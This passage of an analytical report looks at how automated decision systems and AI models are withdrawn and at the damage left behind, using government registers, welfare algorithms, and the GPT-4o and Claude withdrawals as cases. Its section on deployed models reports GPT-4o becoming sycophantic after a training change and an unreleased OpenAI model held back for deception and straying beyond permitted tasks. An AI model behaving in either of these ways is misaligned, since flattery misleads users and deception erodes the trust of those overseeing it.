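Neither collection counts all the systems that governments or companies could have withdrawn, so neither can show whether critical coverage makes withdrawal more likely. Suppose governments had 1,000 systems in use and withdrew 31, of which 17 had received critical coverage and 14 had not. If the press had criticised 100 of the 1,000, governments would have withdrawn 17% of the criticised systems and under 2% of the rest. But if the press had criticised 550, the withdrawal rate would be about 3% in both groups. Redden and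 colleagues' figures are compatible with both scenarios.

Johnson and colleagues included 16 algorithms that were still in use, which allows some comparison. They write, for example, that owners who dealt with critics in private were less likely to abandon an algorithm. But they base this on reading 40 hand-picked cases, without a statistical test. They also count a product as abandoned if at least one customer dropped it, even if others kept using it, as happened with the policing software PredPol.

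Johnson and colleagues' sample is biased towards scandals, and the government collection probably is too, because Redden and colleagues had trouble finding people willing to be interviewed and relied heavily on published material for some case studies. The two collections also share cases, including SyRI and PredPol, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

Both studies are also somewhat dated. Redden and colleagues finished collecting cases in 2020, before most organisations had used a generative AI model. Johnson and colleagues looked at incidents up to the end of 2023 and caution that their phases may not fit generative AI.

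### What official registers record

A complete public register of automated systems would supply the missing denominator. Redden and colleagues recommend that all levels of government keep one. California's experience shows how hard this is. A 2023 law requires the state to list its "high-risk" systems every year, defined as those that assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. For the first list, 198 of 204 agencies replied, and none reported such a system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

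The next list, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), contains six systems in use. One is COMPAS, which assesses prisoners. Khari Johnson reported in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the corrections department had used it for at least ten years. Before the first list, the state's employment department used a fraud-detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020. Copeland and Glaberson (2026) write in *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* that the discovery surprised no one.

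The technology department found more systems the second time partly because it questioned agencies more closely. But the agencies it interviewed had already reported a high-risk system, so the interviews were better suited to removing doubtful entries than to finding missing ones. Six agencies retracted seven entries after reassessing them. The law also exempts the courts and the University of California.

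A register that omits systems in use will also omit their withdrawal. If California had stopped using COMPAS before the second survey, the state might never have listed it. The only discontinued system on the 2026 list is a proof-of-concept language model that one California State University campus developed to screen job applications. The university ended it in October 2025, and the entry gives no reason.

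The US federal government keeps a much larger register, whose 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses of AI, excluding those at the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed systems and 314 retired ones. The other 338 have none of these labels. About 9% of all listed uses are retired, in line with FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

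That 9% can include dropped purchases and ended pilots as well as systems switched off while in daily use, so it is not a withdrawal rate for deployed systems. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency marks a use as retired if it appeared in the previous year's inventory and the agency has since stopped developing or using it. The form has no question about when or why the use ended, and the agency can leave the use out of the following year's inventory. A project that starts and ends between two inventories never counts as retired.

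The 9% also understates how much agencies discarded, because it is a share of a list that had grown. If agencies followed the guidance, all 314 retired uses were on the 2024 list. That list had 1,757 entries, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a growth rate of 69%, which implies about 2,140. Based on those two counts, agencies would have retired between 15% and 18% of the 2024 list within a year. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired 72 uses, according to MeriTalk, or 31% of the 229 it had listed in 2024.

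It is unclear how many of the 314 retired uses had been deployed. Deployed systems make up about 35% of the uses that agencies list as active or planned. If the same share of the retired uses had been deployed, about 110 would be withdrawn deployments. The true number is probably lower, since plans and pilots are easier to drop. Researchers could check by finding each retired use in the previous year's list, but the published 2024 list left out the identifiers they would need. Brookings still matched just over 1,000 uses by agency and name.

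Changes in reporting can also look like changes in use. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop. In April 2026 agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to their "high-impact" uses or stop using them. Around that time several agencies revised their entries, and some removed the high-impact label. Removing the label lifts that requirement, so agencies may have relabelled some uses instead of fixing or withdrawing them.

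Company surveys such as the one by Careerminds count refilled jobs, but a company can refill jobs and keep the software, so these surveys don't show whether the software was withdrawn.

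## What is left to repair after the switch-off?

The US federal AI inventory can list a system as retired, but it has no field for what happened afterwards. Staff may have forgotten how to do the work without the system. Its errors may remain in the records, and the people they affected may still be living with the results. The same kind of automation may also return, sometimes under a different name.

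### Lost skill

In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a company that gave up software for managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The software had automated much of the work of spreading each asset's cost over its useful life and writing off the remaining value if the company scrapped it early. Once the software was gone, the accountants found that they no longer fully understood tasks they were responsible for, and they had to relearn them.

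*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later paper by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, argued that neither workers nor managers at an accounting firm had noticed staff losing skills while the software was running. Staff paid less attention to what the software was doing and checked its results less. An organisation in this position may believe it has a manual fallback and discover otherwise only when it needs one.

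The 2018 study relied on what people at a single company reported, and nobody had measured the accountants' skills before automation. Some of what looked like forgetting may have been due to staff turnover, since anyone hired after the software arrived had never learned the old skills. A refresher course may be enough to restore the skills of people who once knew the work, but newcomers need full training from someone who still knows it.

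A study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, does have measurements from before and after doctors began using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI arrived, they used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

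The researchers compared only the examinations that doctors did without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, the share fell to 22.4% (145 of 648). The six-percentage-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

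It is less certain that the AI caused the fall. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, which was 74% more than in the first. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The results with AI give this some support, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before the AI arrived. This difference is small enough to be chance, but it may reflect a change that affected all the examinations, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Comparing these doctors with others who had no AI during the same months would have helped to separate the explanations.

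The study also did not test whether the doctors' detection rate would recover after a few months without AI, because they still had it on other days. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off. If so, the loss might be easy to reverse.

Organisations can find out how well their staff would cope without an automated system by occasionally having them work without it and recording the results. United ran such a trial in Denver before it switched off its baggage system.

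### Correcting past decisions

England withdrew an exam-grading algorithm in 2020 and corrected its results within days. The government had cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools for the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, its algorithm used the ranking but ignored the teachers' grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should get, using the school's results from the previous three years and adjusting for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and then assigned the grades in order of rank.

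The grading algorithm kept national results close to those of earlier years, but an outstanding pupil at a school with no recent top grades was unlikely to get one. It gave teachers' grades more weight in small groups and relied on them entirely in groups of five or fewer. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so their pupils benefited more often from generous teacher grades.

Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39% of the grades in England were lower than the teachers had proposed. After protests, Ofqual dropped the algorithm on 17 August and let each pupil keep the teachers' grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher. It could do this quickly because schools had already submitted a grade for every pupil they entered, so nobody had to reassess them.

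Switching to teachers' grades raised the share of top grades (A or A*) from about 28% to about 38%, compared with 25% in 2019, so many of the teachers' grades were probably too generous. There were no exam papers to show which pupils deserved the higher grades. Universities had also spent the four days before the switch filling places. UCAS, the admissions service, estimated that about 15,000 students whose first-choice university had turned them down now met its conditions. The government lifted a temporary cap on student numbers, but some courses were full, and universities asked students to wait a year.

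American hospitals had to correct decisions that went back much further. Doctors estimate kidney function from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A formula introduced in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in earlier studies had, on average, higher creatinine levels at the same level of kidney function.

The multiplier could delay a Black patient's transplant. Patients start building up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated function falls to 20 or below, or when they begin dialysis. An estimate of 18 would qualify, but the formula raised it to 20.9 for a Black patient, which was too high. To qualify before starting dialysis, a Black patient needed an estimate of about 17.3 or below before multiplication.

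In 2021 two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that did not include race. By this report's definitions the change was a repair, because laboratories kept calculating kidney function automatically. The network that runs the American transplant system banned race-based formulas in 2022. From January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to identify Black patients on their waiting lists who should have qualified earlier and to apply for waiting-time credit for them. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of credit.

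Hospitals could do this because they still had old blood-test results and could put them through a formula that left out race. The transplant system ranks patients partly by how long they have waited, so an earlier start date was enough to move a patient up the queue. But the correction couldn't help anyone who had died waiting, and the search covered only patients already on the list. Kidneys are scarce, and every patient who moved up pushed others down.

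The exam boards had a second set of results ready, and the hospitals had kept the original data. Officials who have neither must reconstruct each case from surviving documents. This helps explain why some families in the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal were still waiting for damages years after the tax authority stopped using its model.

### Damaged records

Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, launched a debt-collection system called EFI in September 2013, years behind schedule. EFI was meant to collect debts to public bodies, such as unpaid taxes, fines and child support, and to choose the collection method automatically, including deductions from a debtor's wages. SKAT had already cut collection staff because it expected automation to take over their work.

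Under Danish law a debt expires after a set period, often three years, unless the creditor takes a step that restarts that period. A debt collection system therefore needs correct dates for every claim. EFI lacked them, partly because the public bodies that sent in claims had supplied incomplete or wrong information. In 2015 the government's legal adviser found that EFI had collected debts that had already expired, and the tax minister shut it down that September.

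Shutting EFI down ended its automatic collections but left SKAT with millions of claims it couldn't trust. A fine from 2010, for example, might have no reliable record of when it fell due or whether anyone had restarted the limitation period. Someone had to trace its history before officials collected or cancelled it, because otherwise they might break the law again or write off a valid debt.

Parliament suspended the time limits for three years, and later for longer, so that debts would not expire during the clean-up. This protected public money, but it also kept people liable for longer because of the state's mistake. A new agency took over debt collection in 2018 and gradually moved claims into another system after checking them. The state wrote off some debts because they weren't worth the cost of checking or pursuing.

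Meanwhile, the total owed to public bodies rose past DKK 100 billion. The shutdown contributed to the increase because, for several years, SKAT and its successor could not use their strongest collection methods on many of the old claims. Interest also added to the total, and many of the debtors could not have paid anyway.

Västra Götaland had to reconcile three days of records when it stopped using Millennium. SKAT had to reconcile two years of EFI's output, as well as faulty data from older systems. Canada's auditors fear a similar problem if the government moves Phoenix's unresolved pay cases into its new payroll system.

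### PredPol's successors

PredPol, a Californian company founded in 2012, sold software that used the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where crime was most likely during a police shift. Each crime raised the predicted risk nearby for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The software marked the riskiest squares, each 500 feet across, on a map. Dozens of American police departments used it, according to Johnson and colleagues.

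Critics warned that police record more crime where they patrol more, so the predictions could keep sending officers back to the same poor neighbourhoods. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, though its police chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget. Two months later Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to use the software, banned predictive policing.

The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and kept selling to other departments. In 2023 the news site The Markup examined 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that police later recorded. Police there said they had hardly used the software.

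Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, but Wired reported that SoundThinking hired its engineers and acquired patents and customers from it. SoundThinking, which was called ShotSpotter until that year, sells gunshot detectors to police. It already sold ResourceRouter, which suggests where officers should patrol.

Someone searching city contracts for PredPol's name could conclude that police had abandoned predictive policing software when some had only changed supplier. SoundThinking hired PredPol's engineers, but that does not prove that it reused their model or that ResourceRouter has the same faults, so each product needs its own test. Santa Cruz avoided the problem by banning predictive policing itself rather than a particular company's product.

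### The British welfare department's models

Big Issue reported that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is using and developing other tools, was pausing an AI tool linked to suspended claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Asked whether the technology could lead to another Horizon scandal, Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, said, "I really hope not." Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K welcomed the pause but pointed out that a suspension can be devastating whether a person or a computer orders it.

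Another model, still in use, scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to cover living costs until the first payment. If a score exceeds a threshold, the department holds the payment until a member of staff reviews the request. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model led staff to reject about 7,000 requests in three years and directly saved less than £5 million. Nobody outside the department can tell whether that exceeds the model's cost. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the department cannot separate the cost from its other spending on data analysis.

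The department's own analysis, published in July 2025, found that the model was about three times better at finding fraud than random selection. But it sent for review too many requests from older people and people without British nationality, relative to how often staff then found fraud. The typical delay was one day, though people also had to find extra evidence. The department decided to keep and retrain the model.

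The department had enough data to test only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, which was age. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* describes evidence that the model also discriminated against disabled people. The department's analysis could neither confirm nor rule out this discrimination.

The department updates the model with the results of staff reviews, so past selections can influence future ones. If staff reviewed only the requests the model had marked, the department would learn little about fraud among the rest. It reduces this risk by mixing in a control group and hiding the scores from staff.

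The National Audit Office found that the department was also testing four other models in October 2025. Three had been in development since 2022–23 and looked for undeclared savings, partners and self-employment income. The fourth was meant to help find errors in existing Universal Credit claims. The department expected to decide in 2025–26 whether to deploy them.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review. This is probably the fourth model, since it has the same purpose. The DWP said that staff would make all decisions, but researchers warned that some claimants could be disadvantaged.

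On 9 October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and how the results differed between protected groups. The reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and stated that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is compatible with the live test, because a model can select a claim for an ordinary review and the reviewer can then pass it to fraud investigators. The reply mentioned the reviews but not the use of AI in them.

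The new model could affect far more people than the advances model. Staff completed 924,000 of the reviews, which the department calls Targeted Case Reviews, in 2024–25. Claimants get two weeks to send evidence and risk losing their payments if they miss the deadline. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the scheme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

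The department has good reason to choose claims for review more carefully. Until 2025, it selected them by simple rules or at random, and in 2024–25 reviewers found errors in only 20% of the claims they reviewed and nothing wrong with about 740,000. When the department checked a purely random sample for its annual statistics, 24% were wrong, though that check counted errors as small as 10p. A more accurate model could spare many people a review, but if it had the same faults as the advances model, older people and foreign nationals would face a larger share of the reviews.

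Sir Peter Schofield, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Work and Pensions, told a hearing that its approach to measures that work less well was "try, stop, move on" (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). This is sensible if the department also records why it stopped each measure, so that the team building the next model can check for the same faults.

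### A checklist for withdrawal

Frimpong uses "AI debris" to mean what a withdrawn AI system leaves behind in an organisation and among the people it affected, and divides it into six types. The evidence is stronger for some types than for others.

| Type | What remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Staff can no longer do the work well | One accounting case study; the colonoscopy result is disputed |
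| Data | Records still contain the system's errors | Strong for EFI, though some errors were older than the system |
| Procedural | The work is still organised around the system's outputs | Mostly inference |
| Equity | People still suffer from past decisions | Strong, from the Dutch inquiry and American transplant lists |
| Accountability | Nobody is responsible for putting things right | Indirect, from slow Dutch compensation |
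| Legitimacy | The public distrusts the institution | The Dutch cabinet's resignation, which had several causes |

Some of these types are easy to confuse, so Frimpong gives a question to identify each one. For capability, an auditor asks whether staff could do the original task competently today. For procedure, the auditor asks whether the work is still organized as if the system's outputs existed. A welfare office could fully retrain its staff and still use a form with a box for the old risk score.

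The evidence for Frimpong's two main examples differs greatly in strength. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect of Amazon's recruiting tool is an inference. The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal is far better documented, but much of the harm came from how officials recovered money, so counting all of it as AI debris exaggerates what the model did.

The framework also includes a checklist of 13 steps, numbered 0 to 12. An organisation first defines what should trigger a withdrawal, then preserves the system's outputs and decision logs, records what it was actually used for and reviews its failures. Next it looks for damage to data, working methods, skills, public trust and the people affected. It gives those people a way to challenge past decisions and names an officer responsible for any remaining risk. The last three steps are to carry out the repairs, explain them publicly and keep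 a record of the lessons. Each step lists the documents an auditor should expect to see.

Frimpong reports no test of the checklist. The older cases support some of its steps, especially preserving data. American hospitals could correct waiting times only because they had kept the test results. But preserving everything can conflict with privacy law. The Dutch tax authority, for example, should have deleted its records of dual nationality, even though they could help identify people it had treated unfairly.

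The checklist does little to create a fallback before something goes wrong. Ofqual corrected its results within days because schools had already submitted their own grades, which a review after the withdrawal could not have produced as quickly. Staff also need to practise working without a system while it is still running.

Frimpong doubts that many organisations would follow the checklist voluntarily, because they would have to document their own failures and name someone responsible, which could help anyone suing them. Regulators or large customers could require it, and the law could give some protection to organisations that report their failures honestly, as it does in aviation. Without such measures, Frimpong expects the checklist to appeal mainly to organisations with the least to hide.

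## How have deployed AI models been withdrawn so far?

The developer of a commercial AI model shares control of it with the companies that run it and the customers who build it into their work, whereas a government that drops a welfare algorithm usually controls every copy. Since 2023 a developer, a government customer and a regulator have each withdrawn a widely used model. Some of the withdrawals took about a day, and one took seven months.

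### Where the copies are

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A hosted model's weights stay on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. A user's computer sends text to those servers and receives an answer, so the provider can change or stop the model for everyone at once. OpenAI's ChatGPT works this way.

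The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files. Anyone can download them, run them on their own hardware, train the model further and pass on the result. The developer can remove the files from its website or release a better version, but neither step changes the copies people already have.

Some large customers run a private copy of a model whose weights the developer has not published. The developer knows who has each copy and has a contract with them, but may have no technical way to change the copy or switch it off.

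### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic and told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

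The fault came from a stage of OpenAI's training in which the model writes responses, software scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, such as the answer's correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone but had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

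Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI launched it, a decision it later called wrong. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

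By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

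OpenAI's older version could do the same work as the new one, unlike Knight Capital's old software. OpenAI could also quickly limit the damage while it prepared the full rollback, and it had no records to convert. However, the rollback could only improve future answers. Hospitals could recalculate kidney patients' waiting times, but OpenAI had no formula to identify who had acted on bad advice that weekend.

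OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let some volunteers try new versions early. It also promised to announce small updates, which it had not done in April because it expected users to notice little difference. Most importantly, it said it would block a launch over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the measurements looked good.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. The decision is consistent with the 2025 promise, but it was much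 easier than a withdrawal because no customer had built anything on the model or grown attached to it, and nobody had to switch to something else. OpenAI mainly lost time and revenue. The British government similarly lost little when it cancelled a digital ID that no citizen held.

### Why GPT-4o came back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Software companies routinely replace working products with newer ones, but many users objected strongly, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to the model. OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and some preferred the model's warmth and conversational style.

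Users' attachment to GPT-4o gave OpenAI a political problem of the kind deLeon described, in which the people who would lose from an ending organise against it. An office worker may accept a faster replacement for a familiar spreadsheet program, but someone who confides in a chatbot may feel that its replacement is a stranger, even if it performs better on tests. These users had a strong motive to complain in public and could cancel their subscriptions. Users who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to campaign for GPT-4o's removal.

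The decision was also easy to reverse, which helped the protesters. OpenAI still had GPT-4o's weights and the servers to run them, so it could not tell users that restoring the model was impossible, whereas an airline could say that about a machine it had scrapped.

The protest was also awkward because GPT-4o was known, according to The Decoder, for its people-pleasing style, so some users were asking for a milder form of the behaviour that OpenAI had reversed in April. Customers who like a fault put pressure on a company to keep it, unlike the unhappy customers who gave Sainsbury's a reason to fix its depots.

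Over the next six months, OpenAI tried to make the loss of GPT-4o easier for users by working on the personality of two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and letting users choose a style such as "Friendly". On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the plan. The second attempt fits Bardach's point about reducing the harm to those who stand to lose.

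By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI. The remaining group may have been larger than this figure suggests. If the total was close to the 500 million weekly users of April 2025, 0.1% would be about half a million people. OpenAI had also restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

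The retirement was partial, since other companies' programs could still call GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that OpenAI has also let organisations keep some older models for a limited transition period when it moves them to a new one. But business customers could find it hard to tell which notice applied to them. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and the day after the retirement, in Patel's *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry* (2026), a Microsoft customer asked whether a related model would disappear there too. The customer needed to replace it before a live product stopped working.

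According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company designed one replacement, GPT-5.1, partly in response to users who liked GPT-4o, then removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after removing GPT-4o.

### An order to remove Claude

Claude is a language model from the American company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024 and got a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

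The Pentagon still valued Claude when it threatened Anthropic, the model's developer. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also threatened that, unless Anthropic gave way within three days, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let an enemy sabotage military systems. As an alternative, he mentioned declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to provide the model.

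Anthropic refused. The Pentagon said that no supplier should gain a say in military command by limiting what the armed forces could legally do with a tool they relied on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two limits concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions (Fortune, 2026).

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth also told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors had the same period to stop using them on Pentagon work.

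CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only Davies could grant exceptions to the order, and only for critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no workable alternative. Anyone requesting an exception had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

Civilian agencies moved quickly to withdraw Claude. The federal personnel office blocked it on the day of the president's announcement, a Friday. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, and the Department of Veterans Affairs and several others suspended access within days. The health department said it would disable Claude and then, on 2 March, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A careful plan would have reversed these steps, but the president's instruction left no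 time for that.

### Seven months to replace one model

The military could not move that fast. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported in early March that Claude had until recently been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Claude was also part of Maven, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. The military was using Claude in its war with Iran, mainly to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days.

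OpenAI signed a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, Scientific American reported. After criticism, it added limits on surveillance similar to those Anthropic had wanted. Even with the new deal signed, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected in mid-March to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

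In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September and said that the Maven work had moved months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a story Prensa Libre carried in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

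The Pentagon therefore missed its deadline. A Korean summary of the BBC's story, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), attributes the delay to Claude being in several different systems and puts it at about two months, but the period from the end of August to 5 October is just over one month.

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI supplied the replacements. The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a portal where staff can use AI models for unclassified work. The portal already offered Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Approving a substitute can take longer than buying it. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was added.

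It is hard to say how the switch affected quality. Michael said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he had led the dispute with Anthropic and was defending its result. An official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed restrictions on the government's portal, where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their email, so the difference may not mean that Claude was the better model.

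Michael conceded that the Pentagon had made one mistake unrelated to the quarrel, which was relying on a single model. The Pentagon would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind its rivals, and it now intends to keep several.

Removing Claude also disrupted companies outside the dispute. Trade associations told the California court that their members had cancelled contracts and did not know which rules applied to anything they had made with Claude and then sold to the government. A program written with Claude's help can keep running after Claude is removed, and it may carry no sign that Claude was used. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

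### Who could switch Claude off?

Michael had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. That would be a danger with a model hosted by its developer, as OpenAI showed when it changed GPT-4o for all its users in a day. But the Pentagon's copies of Claude were separate from Anthropic's servers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic also couldn't see what the military typed into it. To change the model, Anthropic would have had to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would have tested before use.

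The Pentagon's lawyers later retreated to the narrower argument that Anthropic might tamper with a model before delivering it. Because the military's copies ran separately from Anthropic's servers, the military could keep using Claude through the phase-out, but it had to find and replace every copy itself, since Anthropic could not recall them.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. The California judge suspended the government's actions on 26 March, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second law, citing the war. As MeriTalk explained, this left Anthropic excluded from defence contracts but free to work with other agencies. On 27 August, the California judge ruled that the government's actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

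Some civilian use could therefore resume. In September Anthropic extended its $1-per-user Claude agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, until 31 October, according to Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026). The California judge had also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, started using another Anthropic model, Mythos, in April.

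On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request, warning that the ruling threatened every defence contractor, as Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop on 21 October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published on 20 November, Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the government since 2018.

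Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back into military systems. The California judge said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and the Pentagon has now switched. The court cases will mostly decide whether the government can attach a damaging label to a supplier and keep other companies from doing business with it.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data in ChatGPT, stating that the company had no legal basis for collecting and storing so much of it to train its models. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after giving users more information about their data and a way to object to its use.

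ChatGPT was four months old at the time, so it had little chance to become essential. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) gives Copilot's availability as one reason to expect no effect on programmers' work, but it also cites Italian developers who complained online that ChatGPT had become an essential part of their day.

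*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) tested this with records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code. It compared Italian users with users in other European countries, hour by hour, before and after the ban. The two groups behaved alike on the working days before the ban and over the weekend that followed it. Italian users' output fell by about half on the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project, hardly changed, which makes it less likely that something else had distracted Italian programmers that week.

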